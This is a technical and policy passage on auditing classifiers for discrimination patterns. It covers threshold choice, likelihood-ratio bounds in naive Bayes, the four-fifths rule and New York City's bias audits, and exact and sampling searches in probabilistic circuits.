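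The program HyFair analyses neural networks, using an exact solver to find a first violation and then a randomised search to find records with more clusters. For one network trained on Adult, with 90 combinations of sensitive values, the largest number of clusters it found averaged 17.8, compared with 8.7 for an earlier tool. Only about 4 of the 2,245 violations had the maximum of 19 clusters, so a search that stopped at the first violation would probably have missed the worst cases.

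The number of clusters shows whether a model makes one distinction between groups or many, but not how far apart the outcomes are. A model that gives two groups probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99 has two clusters, and so does a model that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 if a boundary between bands lies at 0.50.

### When sensitive features look irrelevant

Antonucci and colleagues measured the fairness robustness level on 14 datasets. They split each dataset into ten parts and trained ten models, testing each on a different part held out from its training. The models were Bayesian networks, in which arrows between features show direct dependence. The arrows were set during training, unlike in naive Bayes, a special case where they run only from the decision to every feature.

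In 8 of the 14 datasets, including German credit, all ten networks made the sensitive features irrelevant, so every test record had a level of exactly zero. This happened in some of the ten runs for another four datasets, and in none of the runs for the other two, Adult and another census dataset.

The reason is the decision's Markov blanket, which consists of the features with an arrow to the decision, those with an arrow from it, and any other features with an arrow to that second group. Once a record contains all of these, the remaining features do not affect the prediction. In the eight datasets, the sensitive features were always outside the blanket.

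This result holds only for complete records, the only kind the experiment tested. If sex influences the decision only through occupation, it is irrelevant as long as the occupation is known. When the occupation is blank, the network estimates it partly from sex, just as it used ethnicity to estimate the missing postcode in the previous section. A sensitive feature is guaranteed to be irrelevant on every partial record only if the network contains no such route between it and the decision. A level of zero on every complete record therefore does not show that a model is δ-fair.

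Irrelevance in the trained network also does not rule out differences between groups in the data. The 2012 study by Pedreschi and colleagues found gaps of up to 0.589 in German credit, where all ten networks had a level of zero. A network with few arrows smooths over differences that appear only in small subgroups. With only 1,000 records, it is hard to know whether these differences are due to chance or reflect a real disadvantage.

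The experiment mainly tested whether predictions with a low level are also more accurate, and they were. In the Adult dataset, accuracy declined clearly from the tenth of records with the lowest levels to the tenth with the highest. For the eight datasets with levels of zero, the researchers forced the networks to connect the decision to every feature. The same trend appeared, though less clearly where the predictions were already poor. The researchers suggest using an ordinary model for records with low levels and a fairness-constrained model for the rest.

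Part of this correlation probably arises because a sensitive value tends to change the probability most when the rest of the record leaves the decision uncertain, and uncertain predictions are most often wrong. That part would appear even if the sensitive features had nothing to do with the errors.

### Is the difference an effect?

A common objection to all these measures is that a difference between conditional probabilities is not a causal effect. Suppose a bank has two branches. The first approves 80% of applicants and the second 30%, regardless of sex. 80 of 100 men apply at the first branch, 80 of 100 women apply at the second, and the rest apply at the other branch. Overall, the bank approves 70% of the men and 40% of the women. With an empty context, the women's score is −0.15 and the gap is −0.30, but both are zero within each branch.

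These figures fit two different explanations. The bank's website may send most women to the stricter branch, in which case being a woman lowered their chances. Or perhaps everyone uses the nearest branch, and most of the women live near the stricter one because the bank advertised to women only in that district. These women would then have used the same branch if they had been men. The probabilities are the same under both explanations, so we cannot tell them apart by changing the reference group.

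Causal measures use additional assumptions about what influences what. Counterfactual fairness, for example, requires the same prediction for a person and their hypothetical counterpart of another sex or race. Shingaki and Kuroki (2024) propose measures of direct, indirect and total discrimination based on a sensitive feature. Such measures could separate the two explanations only if the analyst already knew how applicants came to use each branch.

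This objection has a good reply when the subject is a trained model. If an auditor changes the sensitive value in a record and the output falls by 0.325, the change caused the fall. This is a fact about the software, so establishing it requires no theory of how people come to have their features. But it concerns the record, not the person, and Antonucci and colleagues warn against reading their measure causally.

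The reply doesn't work for records of past human decisions, such as those studied by Pedreschi and colleagues, because the auditor has only frequencies and cannot rerun a decision with one value changed. A loan officer may have seen documents that are not in the dataset, and a gap between two groups may reflect differences in those documents. The same lift is therefore weaker evidence when it comes from a bank's archive than from a model the auditor can query.

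Causal reasoning can also help an analyst choose the context. The analyst would hold the branch fixed to isolate the direct influence of sex on the branches' decisions, or leave the branch out of the context to include the effect of steering women to the stricter branch. A δ-fair model has to pass in both contexts, so it passes in whichever one the analyst chooses, as long as the data include the necessary features. The disadvantage is that it must also pass in contexts where a difference may have an innocent explanation.

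### When people choose what to disclose

The other objection, also raised in the previous section, is that the score ignores the reasons people may have for leaving a sensitive question blank. Feng, Calmon and Wang (2023), in *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values*, cite evidence that non-white housing applicants and sellers may be less likely to report their race because they fear discrimination. They use the standard distinction between values missing completely at random, values missing for reasons that depend only on what the record does contain, and values missing for reasons that depend on the hidden values themselves. The last case includes people who conceal their race because of what it is.

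The three-feature example shows how this affects the score. Suppose that in context y1, 90% of people with x disclose it but only half of those with not-x do, and that their choice depends on nothing else. About 69% of those who stay silent then have not-x, compared with 31% of everyone in the context. The silent group's true rate of favourable decisions is 0.51, but the model gives 0.64 because it does not account for why they stayed silent.

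If the bank retrained its model to treat silence as information, the silent group's probability would fall to 0.51. Disclosing not-x would then lower a person's probability by 0.10 instead of 0.225, bringing the drop below the threshold of 0.2. No one with not-x would benefit, because those who disclosed it would still have a probability of 0.412 and those who didn't would be worse off than before.

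An auditor can avoid this problem by comparing the subgroup with everyone in the context, whether or not they answered. The average for everyone is still 0.636, so the score for people who disclose not-x is still −0.225. The auditor can also treat leaving the question blank as another value of the sensitive attribute, which here has a score of −0.124. However, a subgroup's score can no longer be interpreted as the effect of disclosure, because the people who leave the question blank are no longer typical of the context.

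Training data can cause a different error when people with one sensitive value are more likely to withhold it than people with another. If the analyst deletes every record with a missing sensitive value, people with not-x make up only 20% of the remaining records in context y1. The average rises to 0.672 and the score becomes −0.260. The difference from those with x remains −0.325, because deleting records changed the sizes of the groups but not the rates within them. A comparison with everyone else is therefore more reliable than a comparison with everyone when the decision to withhold a sensitive value depends only on the value itself.

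Researchers disagree about how a model should treat missing values. Feng and colleagues study missing values in non-sensitive features and argue that a model should use the fact that a value is missing. They prove that for any loss of accuracy below one third, there is a population in which a fair classifier loses at least that much accuracy even with the best way of filling in missing values. The theorem establishes only that such populations exist, but in their experiments, telling the model which values were missing consistently gave a better combination of fairness and accuracy than filling them in.

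Leemann and colleagues, whose work on optional data was discussed in the previous section, argue the opposite, that a model should not infer anything from a refusal to answer. The two positions suit different situations. A poor patient whose record lacks an expensive test did not choose to leave it out, and a model that uses the fact that the test is missing may serve that patient better. But an applicant who conceals their race is trying to keep it out of the decision, and a model that learns from the concealment defeats that purpose.

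## How large must the difference be to count?

The definition of a discrimination pattern allows any threshold δ from 0 to 1. Choi and colleagues use 0.2 in their three-feature example and 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 when they test their pattern-finding method. Selvam and colleagues use the same three values in their tests. Neither paper explains these choices. Choi and colleagues let experts who understand how the data arose decide which patterns a model must not have, so in practice δ determines how many patterns those experts see.

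A threshold of 0.05 lets the disclosure of a sensitive value change a person's probability by up to five percentage points. Whether five points are tolerable depends on the decision. A court deciding on pretrial release has more reason to choose a low threshold than a shop offering a store card.

The three-feature example has 18 scores, and the number that count as patterns falls steadily as δ rises:

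| Threshold δ | Patterns | Involving x | Involving not-x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.15 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The scores have no obvious gap in which to set a threshold. Two of the nine patterns at 0.1 have absolute scores of 0.1002 and 0.1005, so a threshold of 0.101 would leave seven. At 0.05 the model appears to favour people with x as often as it disadvantages people with not-x, but at 0.15 only the disadvantage remains. The approximate parity test also depends on δ, because not-x scores −0.109 in the empty context, which fails at 0.1 but passes at 0.15.

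Raising the threshold also reduces the number of patterns in models of real data. Selvam and colleagues trained a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that represents a joint distribution, on the COMPAS data. The circuit had 7,445 patterns at a threshold of 0.01, 2,338 at 0.05 and 1,164 at 0.1.

The threshold can determine which of two models looks fairer. Selvam and colleagues also trained circuits on COMPAS data that they had altered to weaken the link between sensitive and other features, with the strength of the alteration set on a scale up to 1. The circuit for strength 0.5 had 1,320 patterns at a threshold of 0.05 and 311 at 0.1, while the circuit for strength 0.95 had 659 and 64. But the highest score was 0.208 in the first circuit and 0.225 in the second, so at a threshold of 0.21 the first would have no patterns and the second would have at least one.

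An auditor can avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the model's largest absolute score, which is also the smallest δ at which the model is δ-fair. For the three-feature example, this score is 0.2246. But it depends on a single subgroup and doesn't show how many others come close to it.

### The largest possible score in naive Bayes

In a naive Bayes model, the likelihood ratio of a sensitive value limits its score in every context, whatever the other features are. The formula for the score given earlier used α for P(x | d), β for P(x | not d) and γ for P(d | y). With ρ = α/β for the likelihood ratio, it becomes

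Δ = ργ / (ργ + 1 − γ) − γ.

To find the context probability γ at which the score peaks, set the derivative with respect to γ to zero:

ρ / (ργ + 1 − γ)² − 1 = 0.

This gives ργ + 1 − γ = √ρ, and therefore γ = 1/(√ρ + 1). At that point, disclosing x moves the probability to √ρ/(√ρ + 1). The difference between the two is the largest possible absolute score:

|√ρ − 1| / (√ρ + 1).

Choi and colleagues write the maximum as (2√(αβ) − α − β)/(β − α), which simplifies to the same expression, apart from the sign.

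For not-x, ρ is 0.4 and √ρ is about 0.632, so the maximum is 0.368/1.632 = 0.2251. It occurs when disclosure lowers the probability from 0.613 to 0.387. At the maximum, the two probabilities are always equally far from one half. The score in context y1, −0.2246, is close to this maximum in magnitude. For x, ρ is 1.6, the maximum is 0.117, and the largest actual score is 0.116.

The previous section used the same expression, with an odds ratio in place of ρ, to show that the gap between two groups in the example is at most 1/3. The limit on the score is lower because the score compares people who have not-x with an average that includes them.

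Solving the expression for ρ shows which likelihood ratios are safe in every context. The upper limit is ((1 + δ)/(1 − δ))² and the lower limit is its reciprocal:

| Threshold δ | Safe likelihood ratios |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 to 1.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.82 to 1.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 to 1.49 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 to 2.25 |

A threshold of 0.01 is therefore very strict. If half of all refused applicants are women, the share of women among approved applicants must be between 48% and 52% to guarantee that the score for women does not exceed the threshold. A threshold of 0.2 allows any share from 22% to 100%.

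When x combines several sensitive values, their likelihood ratios multiply. If one value of sex and one value of race each have a ratio of 1.4, neither can have a score above 0.084 on its own, so both are safe at a threshold of 0.1. Together they have a ratio of 1.96 and a maximum score of 0.167. To certify a whole model this way, an auditor multiplies together the largest ratio from each sensitive attribute, does the same with the smallest ratios, and checks that both products are in the safe range. With four equally strong sensitive attributes and a threshold of 0.1, the model could be certified only if no ratio were much above 1.1.

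This check can fail a model that is δ-fair, because the model may have no context near the peak. If the example had only its second feature, the context probabilities would be 0.067, 0.2 and 0.4. The largest absolute score would be 0.189, in context y2, so the model would be 0.2-fair even though the ratio for not-x is outside the safe range. Choi and colleagues handle such cases by restricting γ to the range the contexts can reach. If the peak is outside that range, the largest score is at the end of the range nearest the peak.

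The score has no useful limit when a sensitive value never occurs among people who get the favourable decision. The value's likelihood ratio is then zero, so disclosing it always lowers the probability to zero, and the score can be anything down to −1. In models other than naive Bayes, the expression still gives a limit for each context, but the auditor has to know the likelihood ratio in that context.

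### Absolute or relative?

An absolute threshold treats a fall from 0.15 to 0.05 the same as a fall from 0.8 to 0.7. Selvam and colleagues point out that the first may seem worse, since the person loses two thirds of their chance instead of one eighth. They therefore also define a relative discrimination score:

Δ′(x, y) = P(d | x, y) / P(d | y).

A relative score of 1 means that disclosure makes no difference. The first fall scores 0.33 and the second 0.875. Selvam and colleagues do not propose a threshold for this score. Choi and colleagues also allow a relative version, but think an auditor should use it only when the seriousness of the unfairness depends on how likely the favourable decision was to begin with.

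An absolute threshold can miss severe disadvantage when opportunities are rare. A probability cannot fall below zero, so if P(d | y) is 0.1 or less, no disadvantage in that context can exceed a threshold of 0.1. If an employer hires 8% of its applicants and never hires women, the score for women is −0.08, which is within the threshold even though their relative score is 0, the worst possible value.

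However, like the lift measures in the previous section, the relative score depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. The first fall above multiplies the probability of refusal by 1.12 and the second by 1.5, so someone who cares mainly about avoiding refusals would consider the second worse.

### The four-fifths rule and New York City's audits

The best-known numerical threshold in discrimination law, the US four-fifths rule, is relative. It divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring procedure puts a group at a substantial disadvantage. A panel convened by a California state commission proposed the figure in the early 1970s, and four federal agencies adopted it in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Critics have long called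 the figure arbitrary.

The rule allows a gap of one fifth of the highest rate. If that rate is 0.1, another group's rate may be as low as 0.08, a gap of 0.02. If the highest rate is 0.9, the other may be as low as 0.72, a gap of 0.18, although the second group's rejection rate is then almost three times the first's. No single threshold δ could reproduce this, because 0.02 would be much too strict for common outcomes and 0.18 would miss the complete exclusion of a group from rare ones.

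If the rule were applied to the probabilities in the three-feature example, people with not-x would count as disadvantaged in all nine contexts. Even in the mildest context, (y1, y2), their probability is only 0.74 times that of people with x. The discrimination score with a threshold of 0.2 shows a disadvantage in one context.

Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not count if it is based on very few people. A low ratio also does not prove that a procedure is illegal, since the employer can still defend the procedure as related to the job.

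New York City uses a similar ratio in Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. The law requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

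The auditor has to do this for sex, race and ethnicity, and every combination of the two. With two sexes and seven racial and ethnic categories, there are 14 combined groups. Ratios can differ between combined groups even when they are equal for each sex and each ethnic group. If the approvals in the invented loan table from the first section were hiring decisions, the ratio would be 1 for both sexes and for both ethnic groups. But it would be 0.20/0.70 = 0.29 for the women of group B and 0.55/0.70 = 0.79, just below four fifths, for the men of group A.

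The auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must then give the reason, the number of people in the category and their selection or scoring rate. The 50 women of group B are almost 6% of the 850 applicants, so the auditor would have to include their impact ratio. If only 16 had applied, the auditor could leave it out.

The law does not set a minimum ratio. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.29 meets the audit requirement once it publishes the result, although other laws may still forbid the practice. The required comparisons are limited to sex, race and ethnicity. In the terms used here, they cover only the empty context, so the audit would not find a pattern that appears only among people with a particular job history.

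### US federal policy since April 2025

The federal government has turned against disparate impact, the legal doctrine behind the four-fifths rule. Under this doctrine, a practice that appears neutral can be illegal because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended to discriminate. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to make enforcing the doctrine a low priority. That December, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its regulations for recipients of federal funds.

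In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) directly attacked the 1978 guidelines. The office, part of the Justice Department, wrote this opinion for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. The Justice Department says the opinion helps implement the executive order.

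The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they make employers liable for unequal effects alone, which pushes employers to consider race to avoid lawsuits. It would impose liability for a disparity only if the disparity reflects a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It would also presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are relevant to the job, and require anyone challenging one to identify an equally effective alternative with less unequal effects. The office does not discuss the four-fifths ratio, but its argument applies to any numerical threshold. It notes that virtually every employment practice has some adverse impact on some protected group, and it accepts statistics only as one piece of evidence of intent.

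Former agency leaders dispute this reading of the law, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. They argue that the Supreme Court has repeatedly treated the bans on intentional discrimination and on disparate impact as compatible. They also criticise the office for relying heavily on an opinion by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

*The Death of Disparate Impact*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, explains that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in legislation. Private lawsuits and claims under state law remain possible, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). But the EEOC is shifting its enforcement from disparate impact to intentional discrimination, as Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission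 of Affirmative Action* reports.

The EEOC also plans to rescind its part of the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The government's regulatory agenda projected a final decision in November 2026, effective in January 2027. The EEOC had not yet issued a final rule when the National Law Review described that timetable. The EEOC has said its decision would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines.

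This dispute may matter less for some discrimination patterns than for others. Disparate impact concerns practices that appear neutral. A hiring model that takes sex as an input and lowers a woman's probability because of it may instead count as treating her differently because of her sex. Title VII forbids such treatment directly, and the four-fifths rule does not excuse it.

### When does a difference change the decision?

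The four-fifths rule compares decisions, while the discrimination score compares probabilities. In their abstract, Choi and colleagues describe a pattern as occurring when disclosing sensitive attributes changes the classification, but their formal definition requires only a sufficiently large change in probability.

As an earlier example showed, a disclosure with a small score can change a bank's decision while one with a larger score does not. If the bank approves everyone whose probability is above a fixed cut-off, disclosing x changes the decision only if the cut-off lies between P(d | y) and P(d | x, y). This table shows which of the 18 disclosures in the three-feature example would change a decision at four possible cut-offs:

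| Cut-off | Decisions changed | Their absolute scores | Largest absolute score that changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.036, 0.041, 0.100, 0.109 | 0.225 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.080, 0.086, 0.167, 0.189 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.116, 0.225 | 0.189 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.100, 0.172 | 0.225 |

The only pattern at a threshold of 0.2, (not-x, y1), changes the decision at a cut-off of 0.5 but not at any of the other three cut-offs. At a cut-off of 0.1, a person with not-y2 who discloses x gets the loan because their probability rises from 0.067 to 0.103, a score of only 0.036. No threshold above zero can rule out changed decisions in general, since even a tiny change in probability can move someone across the cut-off if they are close enough to it.

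A cut-off can also turn a moderate difference in probability into a complete difference in treatment. In context y1, where the score is −0.225, a bank with a cut-off of 0.5 would approve everyone who left both the sensitive question and the second feature blank, and refuse everyone who disclosed not-x and left only the second feature blank.

New York's audits of tools that give scores have a similar property, because they use the median score as a cut-off. If equal numbers of men and women apply, and a tool gives every man 0.51 and every woman 0.49, the women's impact ratio is zero. If instead half of each sex scores 0.6, the other men score 0.45 and the other women score 0.10, then half of each sex is above the median. The impact ratio is therefore 1, although the lower-scoring women score 0.35 less than the lower-scoring men.

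An auditor who knows the cut-off can check directly which disclosures change a decision. The result may no longer hold if the bank moves the cut-off, for example because it has less money to lend. The check is also of little use when a bank uses the probability itself to set the interest rate. A fall from 0.824 to 0.651 could then make a loan more expensive without changing whether the applicant gets it.

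## How many discrimination patterns can a model contain, and how are they found?

To show that a model has no discrimination pattern at a chosen threshold, an auditor has to rule out every possible pair (x, y). The three-feature example has only 18 pairs, but a model with 20 features can have billions.

### Counting the candidates

Call every pair (x, y) a candidate, whether or not its score exceeds the threshold. Suppose a model has s sensitive features and n others, each with two values. A sensitive feature can take part in a candidate in five ways: it can be absent, or either of its values can be in x or in y. Any other feature can be absent or have either value in y, which makes three ways. That gives 5^s × 3^n combinations. Some of these have an empty x and so compare nothing. In those, every feature has only three options, so there are 3^(s+n) of them. The number of candidates is therefore

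5^s × 3^n − 3^(s+n).

For the three-feature example, the formula gives 5 × 9 − 27 = 18 candidates. The table shows the number of candidates for three of the usual datasets, and its last column shows how many distinct groups of people those candidates describe.

| Model | s | n | Candidates | Distinct groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-feature example | 1 | 2 | 18 | 18 |
| COMPAS | 4 | 3 | 14,688 | 2,160 |
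| Adult | 4 | 9 | 10,707,552 | 1,574,640 |
| German credit | 4 | 16 | 23,417,416,224 | 3,443,737,680 |

The candidate counts match the rounded figures of 15 thousand, 11 million and 23 billion that Choi and colleagues give. Each additional non-sensitive feature with two values triples the number. Features with more values increase it further, because a sensitive feature with k values has 2k + 1 options and any other feature has k + 1. If one of Adult's four sensitive features had five values instead of two, there would be almost 24 million candidates.

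A program that scored a million candidates per second would need 11 seconds for Adult and six and a half hours for German credit. With ten more non-sensitive features, German credit would take 44 years.

There are fewer groups than candidates because one group can appear in several candidates. The women of group B in the invented loan table appeared in three, with sex, ethnicity or both in x. In general, a group defined by j sensitive values appears in 2^j − 1 candidates, or 15 when j is four, because each value can be in x or y but at least one must be in x.

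A count of patterns can therefore exceed the number of distinct groups they describe. Choi and colleagues found 2,695 patterns, or 18% of the candidates, at a threshold of 0.1 in a naive Bayes model of the COMPAS data. But all the candidates together describe only 2,160 distinct groups, so some groups must be counted more than once. In principle, as few as 180 groups could account for all 2,695 patterns.

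At least 82% of the candidates also match nobody in the German credit dataset. One person with a complete record belongs to about 4.3 million of the subgroups (x, y), so the 1,000 people in the dataset can cover at most 4.3 billion of the 23.4 billion candidates. The model still gives each empty candidate a score, which depends on the model's assumptions about how features combine.

Models trained on the same data can contain different numbers of patterns. Selvam and colleagues report 1,164 patterns at a threshold of 0.1 for one circuit trained on COMPAS, and 1,761 for another.

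### Branch-and-bound search

An auditor can avoid scoring most candidates by proving that whole families of them stay within the threshold. The method of Choi and colleagues is a branch-and-bound search, which builds candidates one feature at a time. It starts with x and y empty and repeats these steps:

1. Choose a feature that the search has not yet dealt with.
2. Add one of its values to y, or to x if the feature is sensitive, and calculate the score. If the absolute score exceeds δ, record a pattern.
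3. Calculate an upper bound on the absolute score of every extension, meaning every candidate that adds more values to this one. If the bound is no higher than δ, drop all the extensions without scoring them. Otherwise, continue from step 1 with the enlarged candidate.
4. After trying every value in every permitted place, leave the feature blank for good and apply the same bound to what remains.

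The search cannot use a candidate's score as the bound, because an extension can score further from zero than the candidate it extends. In the three-feature example, not-x scores −0.109 in the empty context and −0.225 once the search adds y1. This makes the search harder than a search for discriminatory rules with a minimum support. Adding a condition to a rule cannot increase the number of people who match it, so a program can discard every extension of a rule that already matches too few.

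The table shows the search on that example at a threshold of 0.2, starting with the sensitive feature. The bound depends on the range of P(d | y) that the remaining features allow.

| Candidate or choice | Score | Range of P(d \| y) | Bound | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, empty context | +0.086 | 0.023 to 0.824 | 0.117 | drop 8 extensions |
| not-x, empty context | −0.109 | 0.023 to 0.824 | 0.225 | continue |
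| not-x, y1 | **−0.225** | 0.333 to 0.824 | 0.225 | record, continue |
| not-x, y1 and y2 | −0.172 | | | complete record |
| not-x, y1 and not-y2 | −0.167 | | | complete record |
| not-x, not-y1 | −0.045 | 0.023 to 0.182 | 0.100 | drop 2 extensions |
| not-x, first feature left blank | | 0.067 to 0.400 | 0.189 | drop 2 extensions |

The search scores six candidates and drops the other twelve. It finds one pattern and proves that there are no others. At a threshold of 0.23, it would score only two candidates, because the bounds for x and not-x in the empty context are both below the threshold.

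### Why the bound is quick to calculate in naive Bayes

The bound must cover every extension without listing them all. In naive Bayes, the context affects the score only through γ = P(d | y), so the search finds the lowest and highest γ that any further features could produce. It then uses the peak formula from the previous section to find the largest possible score for γ in that range.

The highest and lowest γ are easy to find because each feature multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio, whatever the other features are. For each remaining feature, the search takes the value with the highest ratio to reach the highest γ, and the value with the lowest ratio to reach the lowest. Leaving a two-valued feature blank is never better, because one of its values has a ratio of at least 1 and the other a ratio of at most 1. For the 20 features of German credit, the search compares 20 pairs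 of ratios instead of going through a million complete records.

The same reasoning applies to sensitive values that the search might still add to x. The most favourable addition combines the highest ratios, and the least favourable the lowest. The time to compute each bound therefore grows only linearly with the number of features.

The bound can overestimate a score but never underestimates it. In context y1, the extensions have γ values of 0.333 and 0.824, and their absolute scores are below 0.2. The bound allows every γ between those values, including 0.613, where the score peaks, so the search has to score both extensions. The bound also counts an unused sensitive feature in both x and the context, although no actual candidate can include it in both.

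### How much of the search space remains

To find only the k highest-scoring patterns, the search keeps the best k found so far and drops any branch whose bound is no higher than the lowest score among them. This threshold rises as the search finds better patterns. Choi and colleagues report the share of candidates that this search visited, and the approximate numbers in the table are based on that share.

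| Dataset | Visited for the top pattern | Share | Visited for the top 100 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 120 | 0.8% | 1,460 | 10% |
| Adult | 2,600 | 0.02% | 2,800 | 0.03% |
| German credit | 1,700 | 1 in 13 million | 138,000 | 1 in 170,000 |

German credit has over 2,000 times as many candidates as Adult, yet the search for its top pattern visited fewer candidates than the search on Adult. The number visited depends less on the total than on how soon the search finds a high score and how far the other branches fall below it. It also depends on how patterns are ranked. When Choi and colleagues ranked patterns by divergence score, which also accounts for how many people a pattern affects, the search for the top COMPAS pattern visited between 39% and 64% of the candidates.

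The search for the top pattern also proves that no candidate scores higher, so the model has no discrimination patterns at any threshold equal to or above the top score. For the COMPAS model, the top score was 0.42.

Listing every pattern takes more work because the search has to visit each one. For the COMPAS model at a threshold of 0.1, it has to visit at least 18% of the candidates, however good the bound is. Choi and colleagues report more than a million patterns in their ordinary models of the other two datasets.

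### Probabilistic circuits

This bound relies on the naive Bayes assumption that the features are independent given the decision. Selvam and colleagues extended the search to probabilistic circuits, which can represent dependence between features. Naive Bayes is a simple circuit, and the three-feature example shows how a circuit works.

In this example, the top node is a sum node with two branches, one for the favourable decision with weight 0.2 and one for the unfavourable decision with weight 0.8. Each branch leads to a product node with three leaves, one per feature. On the favourable side, the leaves give 0.2 for not-x, 0.7 for y1 and 0.8 for y2. On the unfavourable side, the corresponding leaves give 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3. A leaf whose feature is blank gives 1.

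To find P(d | not-x, y1), the program works upwards from the leaves. The favourable product is 0.2 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.14, which is multiplied by its weight of 0.2 to give 0.028. The unfavourable product is 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.05, which is multiplied by its weight of 0.8 to give 0.04. The top node adds these to get 0.068, the probability that a person has not-x and y1. The favourable share of this total is 0.028/0.068 = 0.412, the same answer as before.

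A larger circuit can have more sum nodes below its product nodes. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that applicants with a steady job always have a regular salary and applicants without one never do. On the approved side, a sum node could have one branch for people with both and another for people with neither. Unlike naive Bayes, the circuit would then not count the same advantage twice.

The search needs circuits with a particular structure. Two conditions make it possible to calculate the probability of any partial record in a single upward pass:

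- Smoothness: all branches of a sum node cover the same features.
- Decomposability: the branches of a product node have no features in common.

The bound needs two more conditions, as well as a decision node at the top:

- Determinism: for any complete record, at most one branch of a sum node gives a value above zero.
- Compatibility: the circuits for favourable and unfavourable decisions divide the features in the same way at their product nodes.

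Under these conditions, a program can find the complete record that makes the favourable decision most probable, given the values already fixed. It does this by finding the largest ratio of P(record | d) to P(record | not d), again working upwards. At a pair of product nodes, one from each circuit, it multiplies the largest ratios of their parts, because the parts share no features. At a pair of sum nodes, it tries every pairing of their branches and keeps the largest ratio. In naive Bayes, this means taking the highest likelihood ratio for each feature.

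Considering complete records is enough here, because the prediction for a partial record is an average of the predictions for its completions, so it cannot lie outside their range.

The program compares pairs of nodes, so the time to compute each bound can grow with the square of the circuit's size. The circuits in the experiments were small, with 89 nodes for COMPAS, 119 for Income and 291 for Adult. The number of candidates is usually the greater obstacle. Selvam and colleagues give the size of the search space as 2 to the power of the number of features, but this counts only which features are known, so it would give 128 for COMPAS instead of 14,688.

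### Why pruning works less well in circuits

The bound for circuits uses the highest and lowest values that the two probabilities in the score, P(d | x, y) and P(d | y), can each take in any extension. It is the larger of the two gaps between one probability's highest value and the other's lowest. These values can come from different contexts, although a real score always compares the two probabilities in the same context.

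In the three-feature example, the lowest probability after disclosure among the extensions of not-x in the empty context is 0.009, for people with not-y1 and not-y2. The highest probability before disclosure is 0.824, for people with y1 and y2. The circuit bound is therefore 0.815, while the naive Bayes bound is 0.225. With the circuit bound throughout and the same threshold of 0.2, the search would score 16 of the 18 candidates instead of six.

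This is probably one reason Selvam and colleagues saved much less work than Choi and colleagues. To find the top-scoring pattern, their search visited 2.7 times fewer candidates than a full enumeration on COMPAS, 1.3 times fewer on Adult and 1.2 times fewer on Income. Choi and colleagues' naive Bayes search visited about 120 times fewer on COMPAS and 4,000 times fewer on Adult. The models also differ, so the bound may not explain the whole gap.

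Across all settings in the circuit experiments, the saving ranged from a factor of 1.02 to a factor of 24. The largest savings came from ranking Adult patterns by divergence score. The time savings are smaller because the search has to calculate bounds as well as scores. On COMPAS, the search found the top pattern in 24.4 seconds, while enumeration took 40.2 seconds.

### Sampling

Selvam and colleagues propose a sampling method for auditors who want examples of unfair treatment quickly and can accept that the search may miss some. Each run starts with an empty record and scores every way of adding one value to it. It saves the additions that score above the threshold, then picks one of all the additions scored at random, with probability proportional to its absolute score. The run repeats these steps until the record is complete, and then a new run begins. The method calculates no bounds,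 so each step needs only a few passes through the circuit.

In the three-feature example, the first step chooses x with a probability of 44% and not-x with a probability of 56%. A run that chooses not-x finds the pattern in the next step, when it scores (not-x, y1), but a run that chooses x cannot find it. The chance that five independent runs all miss the pattern is below 2%.

A more elaborate version uses the results of earlier runs to guide later choices. For each partial record, it keeps an average of the scores found on paths that continue from that record. It relies more on these averages as the record fills up, so that early choices remain varied.

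Selvam and colleagues gave sampling and exact search the same amount of time. These are the results at a threshold of 0.05:

| Dataset | Time | Patterns, exact search | Patterns, sampling | Highest score, exact search | Highest score, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 3 s | 347 | 751 | 0.2236 | 0.2230 |
| Income | 5 s | 209 | 1,090 | 0.1076 | 0.1658 |
| Adult | 600 s | 37,167 | 113,763 | 0.6725 | 0.6871 |

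Sampling found two to five times as many patterns. The paper describes sampling as consistently better on both measures, but the exact search found a slightly higher score on COMPAS. Another sampling run on Adult, with a lower threshold, reached a score of 0.6935, so the run in the table had not found the maximum.

In a separate test, the sampler examined on average 17 to 48 times fewer candidates than enumeration before it reached the top-scoring pattern. The results varied widely between runs, and on COMPAS the standard deviation was about twice the average. The researchers knew the top-scoring pattern from an exact search, so they could stop the sampler when it got there, but an auditor without that answer would not know when to stop.

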